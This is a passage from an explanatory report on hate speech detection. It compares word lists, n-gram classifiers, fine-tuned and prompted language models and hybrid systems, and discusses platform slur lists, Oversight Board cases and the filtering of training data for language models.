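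Nge and colleagues also tried something close to adding a word list. They gave the models the share of profanity in each text, together with the shares of nouns, verbs and other kinds of words and a measure of capitalisation. On the merged data, this changed the macro-F1 of five models by at most half a point and lowered that of gpt-oss-20b by 13 points. (Both comparisons are with models that already had a correction for the rarity of hate speech.)

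### Mixed Hindi and English

Many Indian users switch between Hindi and English within a sentence and write Hindi in Latin letters, without fixed spellings. Word lists and models that cover only one of the languages miss much of this. Singh, Bhattacharjee and Chakraborty (2025), in *Rethinking Hate Speech Detection on Social Media*, collected 11,725 posts from Koo, an Indian rival to Twitter, and had three people label them. They trained several models on this dataset, IndoHateMix, and on two English datasets. They also tested two models without training them: GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial LLM given only a short instruction, and Perspective. The table shows each model's accuracy.

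| Model | HateXplain | ImplicitHate | IndoHateMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Multilingual BERT, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instruction only | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Perspective | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Llama's lead was largest on the mixed posts. Singh and colleagues report that it beat multilingual BERT even when Llama trained on a tenth of the data and BERT on all of it. But the size of the lead is uncertain. By F1, Llama was only five points ahead of multilingual BERT on IndoHateMix (0.82 against 0.77), and some of the published F1 scores must be wrong. For example, XLM-RoBERTa has a precision and recall of 0.74 but an F1 of 0.33.

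The comparison is also unfair to the two untrained systems. The labellers counted some attacks on politicians as hate speech, including a post that mocked one for his age and looks, and GPT-4o-mini had no information about this practice. The team took the highest of six Perspective scores, one of which is for profanity, so ordinary swearing could count as hate.

The study did not include an n-gram classifier. A plain n-gram model might do fairly well on such posts, because it learns any spelling that occurs often enough, in any language.

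### Hausa, where n-grams may still compete

The best recent result for n-gram-style methods comes from Hausa, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers. *Hausa Hate Speech Detection Using Logistic Regression* (Sulaiman and Ahmad, 2026) applied logistic regression with TF-IDF features to the 6,644 Hausa tweets from *AfriHate* and reached an accuracy of 94% and an F1 of 93%.

On the same language, *AfriHate* reports a macro-F1 of 82.8 for its best transformer and 58.3 for GPT-4o with 20 worked examples. These scores aren't comparable with the 93%, because *AfriHate* separates hateful, abusive and neutral tweets, while Sulaiman and Ahmad merged the hateful and abusive ones. But the neutral class is the same in both studies, and the published errors give F1 scores on it of about 94 for logistic regression, 87 for the transformer and 67 for GPT-4o.

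A seven-point lead over a transformer pretrained on African languages would be remarkable, but there is reason to doubt it. About 48% of Sulaiman and Ahmad's test tweets are hateful or abusive, compared with 40% of the whole dataset, and they don't explain the difference. If they balanced the classes by copying tweets before splitting the data, some test tweets would also have been in the training set.

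Words could still be unusually good clues in this dataset. *AfriHate* searched for Hausa tweets using 185 hateful or abusive keywords, and native speakers then picked out the ones that looked hateful or abusive. The abusive tweets therefore probably share a lot of vocabulary. Simply flagging every tweet that contains a keyword would do much worse, because most of the tweets the first search found were neutral. One of the paper's examples is "aboki", which means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south.

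LLMs have an advantage when there are very few hateful examples to learn from. The Yorùbá data contain only 150 hateful tweets, and on that class the fine-tuned transformer had an F1 of 7, while GPT-4o, with its 20 examples, had an F1 of 53.

### Ordinary tweets

All these datasets contain far more hate speech than a real platform does. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues sampled from all 375 million public tweets of one day in September 2022 and had trained native speakers label 540,000 tweets in eight languages. The paper estimates that 0.29% were hateful, compared with 0.7% in the earlier HateDay study.

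GPT-5.1, a leading LLM of late 2025, was tested with instructions but no training examples. It found most of the hateful tweets, but with very low precision. The best of the trained models, Perspective's score for attacks on identity, had no threshold at which both precision and recall were high. Results were worst for the non-European languages. Newer LLMs may do better, but because hate speech is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can greatly reduce precision.

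Many of the trained models' errors resemble those of a word list. Of the 0.5% of tweets that the models rated most hateful, 38% on average were offensive but did not attack a protected group. The models also flagged tweets that quoted hate speech.

The trained models were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so moderators reading those would find one hateful tweet in about every 22, compared with one in 345 if they read tweets at random. A lookup can't rank tweets because it gives every flagged tweet the same label. A weighted list can, but only among tweets that contain a listed term.

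### A list and a language model together

*Explain the Flag*, published in July 2026, describes a system that uses a list and an LLM for different parts of the job. The researchers first built vocabularies from Wiktionary:

1. They collected every term with a tag such as "derogatory" or "offensive", which gave 11,310 terms in English, 3,749 in French and 965 in Greek.
2. They removed terms that don't demean a particular group, by hand for Greek and with the LLM Claude Sonnet 3.7 for English and French. This left 3,904 English, 1,644 French and 288 Greek terms.
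3. They recorded which characteristic each term targets, such as religion or disability.
4. Claude combined each term's dictionary definitions into a short description that explains when the term is offensive and when it isn't.
5. Two legal experts checked all the Greek entries and a tenth of the others. They were satisfied with over 90% of what they read.

A new message then goes through two separate checks. In one, a program reduces each word to its dictionary form and looks for listed terms. If it finds one, an LLM receives the message and the term's description and decides whether the use is offensive. In the other check, an LLM looks for attacks on people because of their identity, without using a list. The system flags the message if either check flags it, and if both do, an LLM merges the two explanations.

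This solves the main problem of lookup, because the list only selects messages for the LLM to check, and the LLM can reject harmless uses. The description of "snowflake", for example, would cover both the weather and the insult.

Eighteen people from online safety organisations labelled 1,600 tweets, with three people labelling each tweet. The table uses the majority label. The researchers ran the system once with Claude and once with small Llama-based models, which fit on a single graphics card.

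| Language and model | Listed terms only: precision | Recall | LLM without list: recall | F1 | Both: recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Claude | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| English, Llama | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| French, Claude | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| French, Llama | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Greek, Claude | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
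| Greek, Llama | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

The check for listed terms was precise but found only about a third of the hateful tweets, even when an LLM interpreted the terms. Combining the two checks raised recall by 4 to 20 points and lowered precision by at most 5. The small French model, which had found barely half of the hateful tweets by itself, gained by far the most.

Some of the gain may come from the definition of hate speech rather than the vocabulary. The researchers count a derogatory term as hate speech even if it isn't aimed at a member of the group, as when someone tells a friend not to be "a sissy". Without the list, the LLM mainly checked for attacks on people, so it would be likely to miss such messages. The researchers report that also telling it to look for derogatory terms helped slightly but didn't close the gap. They give no figures for that test, which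 would best show what the list itself contributes.

They argue that the vocabularies matter most for rare and new slurs, which an LLM may not recognize. This is plausible, but they didn't score such terms separately or test a model stronger than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which dates from early 2025. A newer model probably recognizes more slurs.

The eighteen people also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. For content, Claude's explanations averaged 4.24 in English, 4.45 in French and 3.35 in Greek. The small models' averages were slightly lower, at 3.92, 4.40 and 3.19. The most common complaints were irrelevant information and wordiness. The raters saw no explanations from an LLM without the list, so the system's advantage over LLMs alone has been shown only for detection, and it is unknown whether the dictionary descriptions improve the explanations.

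### Swear words mislead language models too

LLMs pick up which words are vulgar from their training text, and they often rely on them too much. Ye, Song and colleagues, in *Profanity as a cue*, a paper for a Japanese conference in March 2026, divided HateCheck's English sentences into four groups: hateful with profanity, hateful without it, harmless with it and harmless without it. They tested Perspective and four LLMs with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They then edited the sentences in three ways:

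- **Masking** replaced a profane word with a blank marker.
- **Tagging** replaced it with the label "profanity", so the model still knew that the writer had sworn.
- **Insertion** added a swear word at the end of a sentence that had none.

Masking the swear word in harmless sentences raised accuracy sharply, often to almost 100%, because the models had been flagging swearing that wasn't aimed at anyone. Inserting swear words into harmless sentences greatly reduced the accuracy of all the models. Inserting them into hateful sentences made little difference, since the LLMs recognised most of those anyway.

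Masking also made every model worse at recognising hateful sentences, with Perspective declining the most. This is weaker evidence because the masked words include slurs, and "You are a [blank]" may no longer be hate speech. The researchers acknowledge that masking changed the meaning of some sentences. Tagging hurt performance less than masking did, so the models seem to respond to the presence of profanity more than to particular words.

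The larger models lost more accuracy than the smaller ones when the researchers inserted a swear word. Telling the models to reason step by step reduced this loss for the larger models but often increased it for the smaller ones. The wording of those instructions may be partly to blame, since they told the model to check for profanity before deciding about hate. Because even the larger models had only 12 or 14 billion parameters, the results are weak evidence about the biggest commercial models.

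Llama Guard 3, a version of Llama trained for content moderation, was the most accurate system on harmless sentences with profanity and on the harmless sentences after insertion. But it ranked in the middle of ten systems for how much insertion hurt it on harmless sentences, and for how much masking hurt it on hateful ones. It did well largely because it raised fewer false alarms to begin with.

Ye and colleagues also tested the models on REACT, a multilingual dataset, and got similar results. Adding a few worked examples to the instructions helped most LLMs find hate speech but made several worse at recognising harmless profanity.

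A list of swear words would add nothing useful to a model that already gives these words too much weight. The vocabularies in *Explain the Flag* avoid this problem by leaving out general vulgarities and including only terms that demean a group.

### Questions instead of words

*xList-Hate* (February 2026) replaces the single question "Is this hate speech?" with ten narrower ones, which an LLM answers separately with yes or no. The questions include whether the text targets a protected group, whether it contains a slur, whether it dehumanises or blames the group, whether it calls for exclusion or violence, and whether the writer endorses the message or is quoting it.

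A decision tree trained on labelled messages then classifies the text from the ten answers, which are coded as zeros and ones. The tree might, for instance, flag a hostile text that targets a protected group, unless the writer is quoting someone. Anyone can see which answers led to the decision. One of the ten questions is still about slurs, but the LLM has to recognise them without a list.

For all but the smallest of the eight LLMs tested, the ten questions beat the single question on almost every dataset. With a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.80 on HateXplain and from 0.88 to 0.96 on HateCheck. The ten questions came with explanations and worked examples, and the decision tree had learned from labelled data, so splitting up the question may not be the only reason for the gain.

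The comparison with fine-tuning is less favourable. The researchers trained both methods on one dataset at a time and tested them on others, using three training sets and eight LLMs. In 16 of the 24 cases, the fine-tuned LLM had the higher average AUC on unfamiliar data. The paper's claim of greater robustness rests mainly on relative AUC, which divides the score on new data by the score on familiar data and so favours methods that do badly on familiar data. With the ten questions, the smallest Llama scored 0.64 on familiar data and 0.68 on new data. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.89 and 0.85. It looks more robust with the questions, but a platform would prefer the fine-tuned version because it scored higher on both.

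The main advantage of the ten questions is therefore the explanation they provide. They also make it easier to adapt to a new definition of hate speech, because only the small decision tree has to be retrained.

### What the methods cost

*xList-Hate* reports timings for its system on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The table shows the time taken by the ten questions and by fine-tuning the same model on the 39,568 comments of the Measuring Hate Speech dataset.

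| Model | Ten questions, one text | Ten questions, whole dataset | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.17 s | 1 h 50 min | 50 min |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.63 s | 6 h 50 min | 5 h 50 min |
| Mistral, 24 billion | 1.24 s | 13 h 30 min | 29 h 40 min |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 2.70 s | 29 h 40 min | 35 h 20 min |

The researchers call the computation needed for the two methods comparable, but a developer fine-tunes a model once per dataset, while the system has to answer the ten questions for every new message. At 2.7 seconds per text, one card could process about 32,000 messages a day. Twitter's 375 million public tweets from the day that Tonneau and colleagues studied would need about 11,700 cards. The smallest model would need about 725, but it is the one that the questions didn't reliably help.

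A word-list lookup or an n-gram classifier needs no graphics card. Abusaqer and colleagues recommend CatBoost and support vector machines for developers with few resources because they need far less computing, although they publish no run times. On their data, these lighter models score three points lower on F1 and miss twice as many hateful posts.

Singh and colleagues stress that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B changed only about 4 million parameters, compared with 179 million for multilingual BERT. Training therefore takes fewer computing resources than the model's size suggests, but classifying a message still uses all 8 billion parameters.

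When people review the posts a platform flags, their time can cost more than the computing. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which moderators review the tweets that an AI model ranks highest, at a wage of $20 an hour adjusted for local prices. In the simulation, preventing 80% of users' engagement with hateful English tweets would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. A better ranking would lower that figure, since moderators would read fewer harmless tweets for each hateful one they find.

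## Where are word lists still used to measure and moderate hate speech?

Word lists are still commonly used to search huge amounts of text with little computation. Researchers count listed words to see whether hate speech on a platform is rising. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, keeps lists of banned slurs for different parts of the world. Some developers of language models have also used lists to remove unwanted text from their training data.

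### Counting over time

A fixed word list has advantages for measuring a trend. Running it takes very little computing power, so a researcher can search years of posts. Repeating the search on the same posts gives the same count, whereas a company may update its classifier halfway through a study. Critics can also read the list, remove a word they disagree with, and see whether the result changes.

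But the count depends on more than the amount of hate speech. If H is the number of hateful messages, R the list's recall and P its precision, the list finds H × R hateful messages, which make up a share P of all its matches. The number of matches is then

N = H × R / P.

A rise in N shows a rise in hate speech only if R and P stay about the same. Suppose a platform carries 2,000 hateful messages every month. In April, a hit song has a listed word in its title, and fans post the title 1,000 times. In May, fans stop posting it, and half of the abusive users the list used to catch switch to a code word.

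| | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful messages on the platform | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hateful messages with a listed word | 800 | 800 | 400 |
| Harmless messages with a listed word | 200 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Count | 1,000 | 2,000 | 600 |
| Precision | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Recall | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The count doubles in April and drops to 600 in May, although the amount of hate speech never changes. Researchers can discover the April problem by reading a sample of each month's matches. The May problem is harder to notice because the missing messages aren't among the matches. Finding them takes a random sample of the whole platform, which must be large because hate speech is rare.

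### X before and after Elon Musk's purchase

In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) measured hate speech on X, formerly Twitter, from January 2022 to June 2023, before and after Elon Musk bought the platform on 27 October 2022. They searched five random five-minute windows per day for English posts containing a term from a hate-word list. They then scored the matches with Perspective and dropped posts that scored below 0.7 for toxicity or above 0.3 for sexual content. To allow for changes in overall activity, they also counted posts with the common words "thing", "any" and "tell".

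The team checked the method by reading 100 random matches, of which 44 were clearly harmful. After the Perspective filter, 91 of 100 were clearly harmful. The remaining errors were mostly counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and pornographic posts.

| Weekly average | Before the purchase | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +49% |
| Posts with the homophobic slur | 1,310 | 1,737 | +33% |
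| Posts with the racist slur | 579 | 822 | +42% |
| Posts with the transphobic slur | 115 | 418 | +263% |
| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
| Posts with a common word | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |

(The rows for single slurs leave out the week with the most posts in each category.)

Falling precision probably doesn't explain the increase. If the number of hateful posts had stayed the same while the count rose by half, at most two thirds of the later posts could have been hateful. Precision over the whole period would then have been about 83% at best, but the estimate from the sample of 100 posts is 91%. A change in recall is harder to rule out. If users expected looser moderation and replaced coded insults with open slurs, the count would have risen even without more hate speech.

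The results also don't show that Musk's policies caused the rise. It began just before the purchase, and Hickey and colleagues make no causal claim. The largest spike came in April 2023, when the beer brand Bud Light advertised with the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney. Excluding the week with the most hateful posts, the increase is 44%. Single events can affect the results this much partly because the weekly figures are scaled up from a sample of only about 3,000 hateful posts, or roughly 40 a week.

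An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found that hate speech roughly doubled right after the purchase. The team gives two likely reasons why the new study found a smaller increase. They removed an insult about intellectual disability from the word list, because posts containing it were often hostile without attacking a group. Hate speech was also already higher in the weeks just before the purchase.

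Three slurs appeared in the vast majority of the hateful posts, and antisemitic and misogynist terms were too rare to analyse separately. The study is therefore good evidence that people posted more of those three slurs, but provides little evidence about other hate speech. The finding on likes is less clear than it looks in the table, because ordinary posts also received more likes. The paper reports that increase as 4% in one place and 24% in another, and its weekly averages imply 32%.

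### One month on five platforms

In *Hate of the Nation*, Davey, Miller and Guhl (2023) mapped hate speech for Ofcom, the British communications regulator. They covered public English-language messages from August 2022 on Twitter, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and 4chan's politics board. On Facebook and Instagram, they could access only posts from larger or verified accounts and groups, not comments.

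The researchers built their own keyword list instead of starting from an existing one. They took 633,408 messages by 768 authors whom they had already identified as hateful, and used a classifier to separate the hateful messages from the rest. They then looked for words that were much more common in the hateful messages. They ran a trial search for each candidate to see how many messages it returned and how many were hateful, and an analyst decided whether to keep it. After several rounds, they had 334 keywords, which matched 3,140,324 messages.

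Most of the matches were harmless. The Filipino word for "please" is spelled like a British slur for Pakistanis, and another match was the name of an island in the Philippines. People also wrote about their cats using a word that is also a slur for Black people. The team built filters for such cases on Facebook and Instagram, including one for pet posts. Another filter on both platforms removed every message with a currency symbol, because so many came from advertisements for events and goods.

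The remaining messages went through 22 existing classifiers and 28 word lists. A final classifier used the results to decide whether each message was "plausibly hateful", meaning that at least one reasonable reading was hateful. It selected 422,681 messages, about 13% of the original matches.

People tested the system by reading random samples of the messages that the keywords had matched. They also read separate samples to measure the precision of the final result.

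| Platform | Matches read | Plausibly hateful | Precision of the final result | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | 100 | 74 | 91% | 26,085 |
| Twitter | 150 | 30 | 71% | 394,753 |
| Reddit | 200 | 7 | read by hand | 141 |
| Facebook and Instagram | 200 | 1 | 63% | 1,702 |

Three in four posts matched by the keywords on 4chan were hate speech, but only one in 200 matched by the same keywords on Facebook and Instagram were. A list's precision therefore depends partly on the platform where it is used. The final counts can't show which platform has the most hate speech, because the researchers could search nearly all public tweets but only a small part of Facebook.

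Davey and colleagues ask readers to treat the counts as minimums, but some of the counted messages aren't hateful. A precision of 71% means that about 114,000 of the 394,753 counted tweets were false alarms. The system also missed 9 of the 30 hateful tweets in the sample of matches, a recall of 70%. By these rates, the tweets that matched a keyword included about 394,753 × 0.71 / 0.70, or 400,000, hateful ones, close to the published count. The real total is higher by an unknown amount, because the count leaves out hateful tweets that contained none of the keywords.

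The Twitter count averages about 89,000 messages a week, some 40 times Hickey and colleagues' weekly estimate for the platform before the purchase. The higher count was based on 334 keywords and included messages that were only plausibly hateful. Hickey and colleagues used a strict toxicity threshold, and three slurs made up most of their sample. Such choices can change the count enormously, so counts are more useful for tracking a trend with a consistent method than for estimating how much hate speech there is.

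### A list selects, a model or person decides

Both studies used a two-stage design, in which the list only selects messages and a more careful method judges them. This is mainly to reduce cost, since a list can cut the messages that a large model or human moderator has to review to a few per cent of the total.

The list from the start of the report flagged 300 of 10,000 messages and found 90 of the 200 hateful ones. Suppose a second stage keeps 90% of the hateful matches and wrongly keeps 10% of the harmless ones.

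| | List alone | With the second stage | With a perfect second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful messages flagged | 90 | 81 | 90 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 210 | 21 | 0 |
| Precision | 30% | 79% | 100% |
| Recall | 45% | 40.5% | 45% |
| F1 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The second stage has to read only 300 messages and removes most of the false alarms, but it never sees the 110 hateful messages without a listed word. The recall of the whole system is

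R = R(list) × R(second stage),

so it can't exceed the recall of the list. Even a perfect model at the second stage would miss 55% of the hate speech in this example.

A long list makes more sense when a second stage checks the messages it flags than when the list alone decides what to remove. Adding an ambiguous word then raises the maximum recall and leads to some extra reading instead of a wrongful removal. But a word like "yellow" would send so many harmless messages to the second stage that the list would save little reading.

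The cap disappears only if some messages can reach the second stage without matching the list. *Explain the Flag* does this by running a separate check for attacks on every message, but then the list no longer reduces the amount of processing. A compromise that needs less processing is to send a random sample of unmatched messages to the second stage, which at least allows an estimate of how much the list misses.

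### How Meta decides that a word is a slur

Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, the rule in force in November 2026, bans posts that describe or negatively target people with slurs. It defines slurs as "words that inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" because of a characteristic such as race or religion. Users may use a slur to condemn it, report on it, refer to themselves or empower people, but Meta may remove the post if their intention isn't clear.

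Meta keeps a confidential list of slurs for each "market", a combination of countries and languages. According to Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022), regional staff study how people use a candidate word locally and how common it is on the platforms. They must collect at least 50 posts containing the word, and policy staff then review the evidence. If a post includes a slur from another market's list, software highlights the word for whoever is reviewing the post.

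Meta audits the lists once a year, with extra audits around elections and crises. In response to a recommendation, it also promised to involve civil society groups earlier in the audits, according to a June 2025 update to Meta's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024).

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would rely less on automated detection of hateful conduct and more on reports from users, except in countries in crisis. Reviewers still need the slur lists to judge the reported posts. Meta forbids slurs in advertisements in any context, even where an ordinary post could include them.

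### What the Oversight Board has found

The Oversight Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its recommendations. Several of the Board's cases concern Meta's slur lists, and they include both posts wrongly removed and posts wrongly left up.

In *South Africa slurs* (2021), the Oversight Board upheld the removal of a post that used an especially severe South African slur for Black people. The Board noted that a nearly identical word, one letter shorter, had appeared in an earlier case from India, where Meta had treated it as meaning "non-believers". It took this as a sign that banning a word worldwide is hard, since identical or similar terms can mean different things in different places.

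Words on a slur list can change meaning. The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* concerns "tugeges", a word from the Kikuyu language related to staring in puzzlement. Meta added it to its Swahili slur list in January 2024 as an ethnic insult against Kikuyu people. By then, many Kenyans were using it to mock anyone who follows a politician blindly. In early 2025, a Facebook user wrote that a politician's statement was meant for "tugeges". Meta's automated system removed the comment and put a strike on the account.

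A moderator upheld the removal on appeal, which shows a weakness of the two-stage design. The second stage can restore harmless uses of a listed word, but here the moderator was applying a list that wrongly included the word. Meta took the word off the list in July 2025, after the Board had asked about it, and restored the comment five months after the user posted it. Meta had kept automated removal on in Kenya because of the 2027 elections and the country's history of ethnic violence around elections.

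The Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) recommends that Meta add a Polish word for Black people to its list. Meta had considered the word in 2023 and left it off, arguing that it was historically neutral and that its similarity to other words could lead to wrongful removals. The Board's majority noted that the main Polish dictionaries now mark the word as offensive and that it once also meant "slave". A minority thought that being offensive was not enough to meet Meta's definition. In June 2025, Meta said only that it had begun its usual process for deciding whether to list the word.

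Moderators can misjudge reclaimed slurs even when the rules allow them. In the 2022 case Reclaiming Arabic Words, three moderators in turn judged that a post violated the rules, although its writer had said it aimed to take away the slurs' power. The Oversight Board could not learn why, because Meta doesn't require moderators to record their reasons. The Board recommended that Meta publish how it makes and enforces its slur lists.

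Meta still wrongly removes posts that contain slurs. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), published in June, covers five such removals from five countries. The posts include a drag performer describing themselves with a Greek slur for gay men and a video about a 19th-century Dalit revolutionary whose name includes a caste term. Only one of the posts was in English. In Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), the company admits that all five removals were errors. The five cases can't show how often such errors happen, since the Board selected posts that Meta had got wrong. Meta says that it has started to measure the precision of its enforcement, but it hasn't published the results.

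Better lists wouldn't help with abuse that contains no words. In February 2026, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up two posts that attacked Black people with emojis. It asked Meta to check that the training data for its automated systems include hateful uses of emojis in all languages. Meta committed to doing so in its *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle*.

### Word filters that users set

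Large services also let users make their own lists. YouTube offers creators basic or strict automatic filtering and tools for filtering words, according to *Clicks, comments, consequences* (2025). On Twitch, a live-streaming service, streamers can set the sensitivity for profanity and discriminatory content separately on five-point scales. Viewers get simpler chat filters, according to *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025). *Take the Power Back* (2026), a study of Instagram, describes a basic user-set filter, which removes comments on a person's posts if they contain a string that the person has chosen.

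A personal word filter only matches comments against a list, but it can work better for one person than for a whole platform. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of hate against disabled people, describes a creator who filtered the word "faker" because commenters accused them of faking their disability. Most uses of the word under this creator's posts are probably abusive, whereas a platform-wide list would also flag it in arguments about handbags and football. The creator also decides what counts as a false alarm and is the one affected by it.

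Participants in that study described familiar drawbacks of word filters. One kept adding spelling variants and found the work laborious. Another thought that a preset Twitch filter blocked inoffensive words. A third filtered the keywords of a comment that one account kept posting, but the comments still got through. Most participants had never used a word filter.

Users in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) found word filters easy to understand but rigid, since they check only whether a word is present. Some worried that a switch for hiding the N-word would also hide friendly conversations among African Americans.

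### Cleaning the training text of language models

Developers have also used word lists to filter the web pages from which language models learn. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) examined 55 technical reports and found that the developers of T5, Falcon and Gemma reported using rule-based filters, a category that includes word lists. The reports on ten other models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, mention no filter for harmful text, so it isn't known how common word lists still are.

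They also tested filters on samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and measured the share of mentions of named people that each filter removed. One filter used the Shutterstock list, which contains mostly sexual vocabulary and had been used by the developers of T5. Another used the shortened version of Hatebase by Davidson and colleagues. The table compares both with a trained FastText classifier. The "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

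| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, shortened | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

The Shutterstock list removed mentions of Western women at almost twice the rate of mentions of Western men, partly because many of the women in the removed sentences were pornographic actors. The Hatebase list worked badly on web pages, although Davidson and colleagues had shortened it to make it more precise on tweets. Two of its five most frequent matches on web pages were "slave" and "married to", and filtering out text that contains "slave" removes writing about history as well as hate speech.

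In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested the same two lists and two classifiers on another Common Crawl sample. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, the Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The shortened Hatebase list flagged 3.5% and 5.7%, which the researchers attribute to its lack of words associated with transgender people. These percentages exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they are not the share of all such sentences that a filter would remove.

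Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters had flagged. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so the share may be lower in ordinary web text. The students judged whether removing a sentence would do more harm than keeping it, rather than whether it was toxic. The filters also missed sentences that the students wanted to remove, such as an advertisement for sex work that contained no listed word.
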